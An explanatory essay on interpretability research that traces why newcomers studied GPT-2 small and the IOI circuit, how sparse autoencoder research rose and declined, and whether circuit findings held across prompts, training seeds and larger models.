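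They had been through ARENA, they needed to beat ACDC on its own tasks, and their adviser had helped discover the IOI circuit. Any one of these would have been enough to lead them to IOI, so it is impossible to say which did. A count that attributed the paper to either tutorials or method research would be wrong. Rager, at least, didn't stay with small models, and co-authored the nnsight and NDIF paper the following year.

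Well-known laboratories can influence a newcomer's method without changing which model the newcomer studies. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi took the framing of their study from Anthropic's work on tracing circuits in its Claude models, but they studied GPT-2 small. If laboratories alone determined what people studied, more of these projects should have moved to larger models when they adopted the laboratories' methods.

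The evidence that the job market was a reason is weaker. People who need a finished project to show employers have reason to choose a familiar circuit, but employers who build or test current models might be more impressed by work on those models. The ARENA participant who asked for less interpretability had the industry's priorities in mind. So the job market could have pushed people towards IOI in 2023 and away from it by 2026.

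### The earlier concentration on BERT

Researchers studying syntax had already relied heavily on one model, BERT, which accounted for 30% of the results that Graichen and colleagues reviewed. If a careful count found GPT-2 small in a similar share of circuit papers, that would not be unusual enough to need a special explanation.

The comparison with BERT has limits. BERT had its own example code and guides, so it doesn't show what happens in a field without teaching materials. It was also one of the best models available when researchers took it up, and many companies used it, so there were practical reasons to understand it. GPT-2 small was already three years old and far behind the best models when the IOI paper appeared, so researchers had less reason to care about it for its own sake. That makes cost, existing circuits and tutorials more important as explanations for its use. We also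 can't learn anything about IOI from the comparison, since researchers could share a model and still study hundreds of tasks.

### What would isolate the tutorials' effect

The explanations differ in who should have used GPT-2 small and IOI the most, and in what should have made them stop.

| Explanation | Who should use them most | What should reduce their use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People with little hardware, but on any small model and any task | Cheaper access to larger models |
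| Method research | People testing new circuit methods, whatever their experience | Benchmarks built on other tasks |
| Mentors and laboratories | People whose mentors study circuits | Mentors changing subject |
| Tutorials | People who learned from the notebooks | New examples in the notebooks |

Timing is the easiest thing to check. Research on GPT-2 models predates the tutorials, so the tutorials can't have started it. Dates help much less with IOI, because the IOI paper and the first tutorials appeared within months of each other. Either could explain a rise in IOI projects during 2023.

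The later move away from IOI is more informative. Nanda's scholars were already working on newer subjects in summer 2025, before his September guide suggested similar projects, so the guide can't have caused that change. But Nanda was also their mentor and could have told them in person what he later wrote down, so the timing doesn't show whether the change came from his teaching or from something else.

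A second approach, for which some evidence exists, is to compare people who used the tutorials with people who didn't. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-2 small and IOI before there was any IOI tutorial, and the MIB researchers, many of them established academics, kept both for comparison. Tutorials were clearly not necessary for the choice. Measuring how much they influenced beginners would require beginners who never saw them. Such people are hard to find, because even researchers who skipped the courses often used the same software. Hanna and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments in TransformerLens.

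People ARENA rejects can still work through its exercises online. Comparing the applicants it only just rejected with those it only just accepted would therefore measure the effect of attending the programme, with its teachers and other participants, more than the effect of the exercises.

The third approach is to see whether projects changed after a course did. A simple before-and-after comparison would give tutorials the credit for everything else that happened in the meantime, so it needs a second programme whose course stayed the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of projects using IOI fell from 40% to 15% at the programme that changed its course, and from 35% to 20% at the one that didn't. The estimated effect of the change is

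(40 − 15) − (35 − 20) = 10 percentage points

and not 25. This assumes that the two programmes would otherwise have followed the same trend.

ARENA has revised its curriculum several times, and not always by adding small-model exercises. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank McDougall for writing an nnsight tutorial for ARENA 3.0, which gave newcomers a way to work on much larger models. If tutorials influence which models newcomers use, capstones should have begun to use larger models after that, but too few past capstones are public to check this.

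An experiment would give the clearest answer. A course could randomly assign half its learners a notebook that loads GPT-2 small and an IOI prompt, and the other half the same lesson with a different small model and task. It could then record which model and task each person chose for their first independent project. The experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share who chose GPT-2 small. That is roughly six ARENA cohorts, or more if participants work in teams, but a free online notebook could reach that many learners much sooner.

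## Whether sparse autoencoder research followed tutorials or laboratories

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but the rise of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a useful test case, with more informative dates than indirect object identification (IOI). The first lessons on SAEs came after the founding papers and before most of the growth in research, so they could have contributed to that growth but can't have started it.

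### Who did the founding work

In 2022, Anthropic researchers published results suggesting that superposition is common in neural networks. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report published that December by the AI company Conjecture, proposed a way to separate the overlapping features. Conjecture's researchers built artificial activations from features they had chosen, then trained a sparse autoencoder to see whether it would recover them. With the right settings it recovered nearly all of them, which slightly surprised the researchers. The results on a small six-layer language model looked different, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the method had worked.

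Conjecture published early so that others could build on the idea but kept its code private. In June 2023, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiment and released code that anyone could use.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) then trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 describe each feature from example texts and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict where the feature would be active. These predictions were more accurate for SAE features than for directions found by older methods, though the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. The SAEs also lost information. When they replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's copy, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing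 between) rose from 25 to 40.

The team also tested its features on IOI, which it chose as a simple behaviour that others had already studied. It used activation patching and ranked the features with ACDC. Patching a few SAE features changed the model's predictions as much as patching a larger number of components from an older method. This early SAE work therefore used the field's usual task and testing method, but on a different model.

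Much of this work came from people outside the large laboratories. Cunningham had taken part in MATS, two of the other four authors had grants from charitable funders, and the last author, Lee Sharkey, had co-written Conjecture's report. The paper doesn't give anyone's previous experience, but Cunningham's time at MATS suggests that at least one of the three joint first authors was fairly new to the field.

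Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed in October. The team studied a one-layer transformer but trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used. All 24 authors worked at Anthropic. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of Cunningham's team wrote that both groups had followed Conjecture's lead, though he didn't know how directly Conjecture had influenced Anthropic.

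Junior researchers helped write one of the two founding papers without an SAE course to learn from. They had a public report, an experienced collaborator and enough computing power. A single training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

### Lessons came before the peak

Nanda released *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* 19 days after Anthropic's paper, with code, trained SAEs and a tutorial notebook. McDougall published ARENA's first SAE exercises on 29 November 2023. Most covered superposition in toy models, and the last set, on an SAE for a language model, was based on Nanda's notebook.

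In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall advises that interpretability exercises cover a "currently active area of research". He left out causal tracing, an influential older technique, partly because few people were still working on it. Under this policy, a subject has to attract researchers before ARENA teaches it.

There seems to be no count of sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers by date, but forum posts give a rough idea of the timing. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish early results, had at least 170 posts listed on its *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page by April 2026.

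| Quarter | Posts (at least) | Papers, tools and lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2022 | 1 | Conjecture's interim report |
| Jan–Mar 2023 | 0 | |
| Apr–Jun 2023 | 4 | Public code for Conjecture's experiment |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 6 | Cunningham and colleagues' paper |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 9 | Anthropic's paper, Nanda's notebook, first ARENA exercises |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 17 | Free SAEs for GPT-2 small |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 22 | Anthropic and OpenAI results on Claude 3 and GPT-4 |
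| Jul–Sep 2024 | 38 | Early access to Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 23 | Much larger set of ARENA exercises |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 17 | Google DeepMind's negative results |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 12 | MIB |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 6 | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 6 | |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 6 | |

Only 14 of the posts appeared before Nanda's notebook, so lessons were available during nearly all the growth, but researchers also had several other reasons to study SAEs. The busiest quarter came just after Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that the method worked on far larger models. *A Gentle Introduction to Sparse Autoencoders*, a beginner's guide from September 2024, calls SAEs the "current hot topic" and points to those two results.

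Newcomers who wanted an interpretability job at a laboratory also had good reason to learn about SAEs, whatever the courses taught. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. Anthropic's interpretability team had hired 10 people the year before. It now had 17, a significant fraction of all interpretability jobs, and planned to keep growing (Anthropic, 2024).

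The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, attributes much of the boom in sparse autoencoder research to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he mentored. Two of the main tools for GPT-2 small came from MATS, which fits this account. If the post is right, mentoring helped cause the boom, which is a different explanation from people copying a notebook.

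### Free tools brought SAEs to GPT-2 small

Neither founding paper used GPT-2 small. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for it in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a MATS project with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. Each SAE has 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions:

12 × 32 × 768 = 294,912 features

Bloom explained that GPT-2 small, though not very capable, was a kind of prototype because researchers had already studied it extensively. Sparse autoencoders were a new method, but the choice of model came from the research that the early tutorials had taught.

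The main obstacle to training an SAE was getting it to work, rather than money. One of Bloom's earlier runs took 20 hours and might have cost about $10. But some features "die", meaning they never activate and waste capacity, while others activate so often that they are hard to interpret. Bloom first attributed his improved results largely to a new trick for reviving dead features. Someone then found an error in his code for the trick, and he concluded that the SAEs had few dead features partly because he had made them smaller. Anyone who downloaded the finished SAEs could skip the training and start looking at features.

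Tools can amplify a trend without starting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper makes 200 people want to try SAEs. If 10% of them can train a good one, there will be 20 projects. If ready-made SAEs let 60% get started, there will be 120. The tools account for the extra 100 projects, but without the paper there might have been no projects at all.

The day after Bloom's release, another MATS team published *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, along with SAEs for the model's attention layers and a notebook for loading them. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features, lists at least five sets of SAEs for GPT-2 small from February to July 2024. One is from OpenAI, so a large laboratory also made it easier to keep using GPT-2 small.

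In October 2024 McDougall greatly expanded ARENA's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* to teach people to load ready-made SAEs and look up their features on Neuronpedia. In one of the two main groups of exercises in its longest part, learners return to the usual task and search for features in the IOI circuit. The course also covers SAEs for Gemma 2B and a model of the board game Othello, so learners weren't confined to one example.

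The free tools probably influenced which model newcomers studied more than whether they studied SAEs. Someone could take up SAEs because Anthropic had made them exciting, then choose GPT-2 small because its SAEs were free. The 2026 study of why GPT-2 small fails at IOI, for example, used ready-made SAEs.

### What happened when researchers tested SAEs

A feature with a sensible label isn't necessarily useful. By early 2025, several groups were comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

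*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one such comparison. The team wanted to detect when a user asked a model for something harmful. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features might be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

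They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, using activations from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A separate set of 3,850 examples came from different sources and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In some prompts, the model only had to do something innocent with a harmful request, such as repeat it in capital letters, so a detector that reacted to alarming words alone would misclassify them.

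| Detector | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the full activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Poor | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe applied to the SAE's copy of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one applied to the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost some relevant information. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. Even so, the probe is the better choice for a detector, and it also needs less compute.

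The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research, speculated that the field had over-invested in it, and publicly advised other researchers to expect less from the method. The authors included Nanda, Conmy and McDougall, who had written the early SAE lessons or mentored the people who built the tools.

Junior researchers did some of the testing too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) came out of Nanda's MATS stream a month earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the paper's two lead authors, explains that probes built on SAE features did not consistently beat simpler methods, even in difficult conditions where they might have been expected to help. An earlier version of the work was more favourable to SAEs.

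The MIB benchmark tested whether SAE features match the steps of a calculation. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 13 + 25 does not. If a feature represents the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better on this kind of test than neurons, the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations.

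The best method in that comparison, distributed alignment search, learns where to intervene from examples of the variable in question. SAEs are trained without such examples, so doing worse than this method isn't very damaging. Their failure to beat the neurons is more damaging, because neurons are available without training an SAE and SAEs were meant to improve on them.

Steering was another obvious use of SAEs. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared methods that change a model's internal activations, including SAEs, with prompting and fine-tuning. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better. A researcher can make a model write about cake by increasing the strength of a "cake" feature, but asking for text about cake is easier and often works better.

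The usual quality scores for SAEs were also less informative than they looked. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar scores for trained transformers and for ones with random weights. A random network hasn't learned anything, so a good score can't by itself show that an SAE has found what a model learned. Many newcomers' projects had tried to improve scores of this kind, and some of that effort may have had little value.

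### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The tests above were for harmful intent, a carried digit and cake, which are all concepts that someone chose in advance. Once people know what they are looking for, they can collect examples and train a probe, or write a prompt. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs for cases where the researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters. Good results on these tests would have helped the case for SAEs, but bad results don't rule out this use.

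In their own project, Smith and colleagues found through SAE features that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a detector could tell them apart by formatting alone. They cleaned the data before running the comparison, which made the linear probe's result more trustworthy. They thought they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and other researchers had found simpler methods similarly effective for finding such problems.

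The May 2026 study of IOI failures is a more recent case. The "cryptographic keys" feature failed as an explanation, but it helped researchers notice a group of prompts that the model kept getting wrong. The classifier trained on raw activations was just as accurate but wouldn't have given them a reason to look at keys. They could have found the same group by sorting the failures by the object in each sentence, but only if someone had thought to try it.

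This makes SAEs a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, provided researchers test those hypotheses by other means. In 2024, many people hoped for a much larger role, because it seemed that SAEs might reveal the basic concepts in any model.

### The crowd shrank while the lessons grew

agarriga considers Google DeepMind's announcement the turning point for SAEs. On LessWrong, however, the decline started earlier. Posts fell from 38 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23 in the fourth, before any of the 2025 tests described above, and the announcement came only at the end of the next quarter. Doubts had been circulating for some time. In March 2024 one researcher reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 facts about the board in a model of Othello. In August Lewis Smith, who later co-led the Google DeepMind project, published a post arguing that a strong version of the theory behind SAEs could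 be wrong.

The timing is evidence against the view that tutorials drive research. McDougall expanded ARENA's SAE exercises just as the number of posts began to fall, and the number kept falling for three more quarters while the lessons remained free online. Newcomers were evidently responding to something besides the tutorials. The decline was probably partly because results were disappointing, the most obvious SAE projects had already been done, and some researchers had found ideas they liked better. Sharkey's group, for example, moved to methods that break down a model's weights instead of its activations.

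Counts of forum posts probably overstate the decline in SAE research. They depend on authors and readers tagging posts, and researchers may move from forums to conferences as a subject matures. SAE posts fell by more than half in 2025, while conference papers on mechanistic interpretability rose sharply. Some researchers also switched to similar methods, such as the transcoders used in attribution graphs.

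Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) continued in 2026. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to explain features from a model's weights, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs to explore a model's concepts. SPAR's projects that spring used sparse features as often as probes. Courses also kept teaching the method. Sankaran published the lesson *Sparse Autoencoders* in April 2026, and McDougall's *New ARENA material* divides the SAE exercises between a section on probes and one on circuits.

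A promising result can therefore attract many researchers to a method before there is a tutorial, and their numbers can fall while good tutorials are still available. This weakens the case that tutorials determine which methods newcomers use, but it is weaker evidence about which models they use. After July 2024, Neuronpedia lists no new release for GPT-2 small until November 2026, when it added two. Both were new ways to examine the internals of the same 2019 model, though not sets of SAEs.

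## Whether findings from GPT-2 small held for other prompts and models

Using the same small model year after year does little harm if what people learn from it is also true of other models. Researchers have tested this for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit and some of its parts by varying the prompt wording, the random seed used in training, the length of training and the model size.

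Their results look contradictory unless one separates three claims that people make when they say a finding generalises:

- The same heads do the job. Head 9.9 copies the name in the original prompts and still copies it in new ones.
- The same algorithm does the job. The model still detects the repeated name and copies the other one, whichever heads carry out the steps.
- The same method works again. Patching, or something like it, finds a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, even if the circuit looks nothing like the first one.

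The claim about heads makes literal sense only within one model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two training runs could produce identical Name Mover Heads, one at 9.9 and the other at 9.2. Between models, researchers can at most check whether similar heads appear at a similar depth.

### New prompts in the same model

The published algorithm for IOI, which discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains, works only if one of the names isn't repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that break this condition. Their "DoubleIO" prompts insert "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. Their "TripleIO" prompts mention Mary a third time, so a model that discards the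 name it has seen most often should wrongly answer "John".

The team made 200 prompts of each kind and gave them to the full model and to the published circuit on its own.

| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, published circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

GPT-2 small did worse on the new prompts but still tended to favour "Mary". On DoubleIO, the average logit difference of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 for "Mary". The three-step recipe is therefore an incomplete account of what the model does.

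More surprisingly, the circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the published circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a route into the Duplicate Token Heads. Testing the circuit means cutting every route outside it, including those from the second "Mary". The heads can then detect only the repetition of "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the test in effect gives the circuit the name to avoid. In the full model, some of the same heads, such as 3.0 and 8.6, divide their attention about evenly between the two repeated names. Ordinary IOI prompts repeat only one name, so running more of them could not have revealed the problem.

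The team then looked for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. Path patching identified the same 26 heads and no others. The new circuits kept the original 110 connections and added only ones that carry information about the repeats of "Mary", 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. They reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, respectively. The team built them by adding to the old circuit, which favours a large overlap, but it also measured the effects of heads throughout the model and would probably have noticed an important new one.

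The extra connections don't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, because word order also matters. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's average logit difference was 2.8 when the right name came first and 1.2 when it came second. Head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, which the recipe gives no reason to expect. The model used the same heads on the new prompts, and the same method worked again, but the published algorithm needed revision.

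A broader test gave a less favourable result. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote seven versions of IOI that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, such as one with three people instead of two. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, to find a separate circuit for each version from 600 prompts. They paired related versions and tested each circuit on 200 prompts from the other version in the pair. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit performed worse than the version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

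| Model | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the 7 pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 14 pairs in the two larger models did. These numbers are too small to show that GPT-2 small is worse. If the three successes had been distributed at random among the 21 pairs, there would have been about a 27% chance of none falling in GPT-2 small.

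Circuits found in large models on other tasks also often failed to transfer between prompts. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found from questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across all four tasks in the study, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways. Circuits are therefore often specific to a prompt format, and someone who had avoided GPT-2 small would have had the same problem.

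The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rai and colleagues counted a circuit as failing only when it underperformed. The published IOI circuit would probably have passed that test on DoubleIO, since it did better there than the circuit built for those prompts. Most of the failures Rai and colleagues found occurred because a circuit lacked something the new prompts required, which can happen even when most of the heads are the same.

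They also showed that a single circuit can score high even when the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently solves the two tasks differently. Yet a circuit found from an equal mix of both tasks' prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The original IOI paper reported a single circuit for all its templates, and the model may treat some of them differently despite that circuit's high score.

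### The same design, retrained

A model's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. With another seed, GPT-2 small might have learned IOI differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by comparing GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture. Stanford researchers had trained the five with the same recipe but different seeds, in a project called Mistral (unrelated to the French company).

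The comparison uses a measure of circuit size based on activation patching. Take two IOI prompts that differ only in which name they repeat, and patch a chosen set of heads at the last word of the first prompt with their outputs from the second. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers the second prompt's answer. Then:

circuit size at threshold τ = the fewest heads whose swap succeeds on more than a share τ of prompt pairs

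With τ = 0.9, a model has a circuit size of 3 if some set of three heads flips the answer more than 90% of the time and no smaller set does. He and colleagues used 2,048 prompt pairs. In each model they tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads. They also tested each head alone and every pair among all 144 heads, in case the shortlist had missed a smaller set.

| Model | Task accuracy | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
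|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models choose the right name almost every time, but GPT-2 small spreads the decisive information over more heads than any of the copies. At the higher threshold it needs four heads, counting only sets drawn from its shortlist. This difference can't be attributed to the seed, because Stanford's training recipe also differed from OpenAI's, and Stanford's models scale their attention scores differently. Only comparisons among the five copies isolate the effect of the seed. All five need two heads at the lower threshold.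 At the higher threshold, three of them still need two heads and the other two need three.

That split is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it looks. Seeds 49 and 343 clear the 0.9 threshold by less than one percentage point, so at 0.91 they would also need three heads. The number of heads needed also changed by one within a single copy during training, which is as large as the difference between copies. Over the second half of seed 21's training, the success rate of its best pair of heads went from 95.8% to 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%, so at a threshold of 0.95 it needed two heads, then three, then two again, while its accuracy hardly changed.

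The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Each copy instead relies on one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10, the layers where GPT-2 small has its Name Movers. This suggests that the copies divide the task among their heads similarly to one another but differently from GPT-2 small, although a head's layer alone doesn't establish what it does. The measure also covers only the last word of the prompt, so it misses heads that act at earlier words, such as the Duplicate Token Heads.

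Repeating this comparison with fewer prompts could easily give a wrong result. He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of testing many sets of heads on one batch and reporting that some set clears the threshold. When the best set was actually half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice gave a false positive 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every attention head, not only those used for one task. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each version of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, and averaged the scores over the copies.

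Heads in the middle layers matched worst across copies. In one eight-layer design, the average match fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In designs with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the model, and GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition Heads fall within that range. Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads more alike across copies and barely changed the quality of the models' predictions. So how specific a circuit is to one model depends partly on training choices that have little to do with the task.

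The residual stream, the running total that all the heads add to, was more similar across copies than the heads were. Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But the result fits the idea that models can compute similar things with different parts.

### Longer training and larger sizes

The clearest case in which the heads changed but the algorithm stayed the same comes from Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the same data and released with 154 saved checkpoints each. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model never learned IOI. In the others, Name Mover Heads appeared after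 about 2 to 8 billion tokens, while the models were improving at IOI or just before.

Individual heads then gained and lost roles as training continued. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 had been the main head for continuing sequences, such as counting from 11 to 12, but lost that role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same throughout.

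To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. At each checkpoint they then calculated:

importance of a step = effect of disabling the heads assigned to it / effect of disabling every head that could have done it

This ratio did not drop, as it would have if heads unrelated to the original algorithm had taken over. The heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70% of the possible effect and the other steps generally for more than half, with no sudden shift when individual heads changed roles. The ratios were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The result fails the test of whether the heads stayed the same but passes the other two, because the algorithm persisted and the same methods could find it at each size.

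The three-step outline of GPT-2 small's algorithm also holds in the Pythia models, but the details differ. GPT-2 small has two Negative Name Movers, which push the output away from the right answer, while similar heads in Pythia help by pushing it away from the wrong one. The smallest Pythia model that can do the task, with 160 million parameters, also differs from GPT-2 small in not using Duplicate Token Heads. It relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name, whereas larger Pythia models use both kinds of head.

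All the models in the study belong to one family and were trained on the same text, which makes agreement between them more likely. Tigges and colleagues also had to choose tasks that small models could do, and they thought harder tasks might allow a wider range of solutions. Larger models used more components for the same task, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size on IOI, so the full circuit may get harder to describe even if its outline stays the same.

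Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed a finer way to describe what two models share. He lists five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding might carry over:

- function, where components in both models do the same job;
- development, where they appear at about the same point in training;
- position, where they sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth;
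- relations, where they connect to other components in the same way, as when one kind of head feeds another;
- configuration, where they correspond to the same region or structure in the space of possible weights.

A claim that the same heads recur is mainly about position, while a claim that the same algorithm recurs is about both function and relations. Whether a method works again is not on the list because it concerns the researcher's tools.

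Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small includes two such heads. Trott used 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he ran each model on sentences from ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

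Previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The average correlation between two models' training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their strongest heads gave more attention to the previous token.

Position was much less regular. In the smallest models, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and across model sizes the strongest heads tended only loosely towards the middle layers. Trott measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to the output, so the study can't show that they do the same job. He chose a very simple kind of head and closely related models, reasoning that a search for general findings should succeed at least there.

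Findings from a small model can also fail to hold in a larger one. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model distinguish a word's meanings, such as those of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, heads 3.1 and 3.2 seemed to do this, because at "lamb" they attended strongly to the word before it, and they began doing so as the model improved at the task.

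Changing the prompts undermined that account. When the researchers wrote "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.2 mostly attended to "of", so it had largely been attending to the previous word, whatever it was. Head 3.1 still attended to the adjective, but when a verb or another noun gave the clue to the meaning, an almost entirely different set of heads responded. In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the clue regardless of its position or part of speech.

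Someone who had tested only Pythia-14M might have concluded that language models have no general heads for this task. That may be wrong for the larger model, although the evidence there is mixed too. Disabling six of its most promising heads had a tiny effect on average and none in its best layer, perhaps because other heads do the same work. Pythia-14M was also bad at the task. Its scores explained 15% of the variation in people's judgements, against 52% for the larger model. The case shows why people should be cautious when a small model does a task badly, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small would have misled anyone, because GPT-2 small is about nine times the size of Pythia-14M.

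### Llama, Qwen and other newer models

Most of the models above are small by current standards. He and colleagues also measured IOI circuits in seven chat models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models had between 336 and 1,280 heads each, but in every one, swapping a set of at most seven heads at the last word flipped the answer more than 90% of the time. The method worked again, and the reliance on a few heads at the end of the prompt isn't unique to GPT-2 small. The experiment doesn't trace what those heads do, so it can't show that Qwen or Granite follows the three-step recipe.

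Circuit size didn't consistently increase with model size, so the circuit size in one model couldn't be used to predict it in the next size up. On a task about capital cities, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three. All three models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks beyond attention heads to small sets of directions in a model's activations that control the answer. It tests IOI in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In all six models, a set of directions at the last word was enough to reverse the answer.

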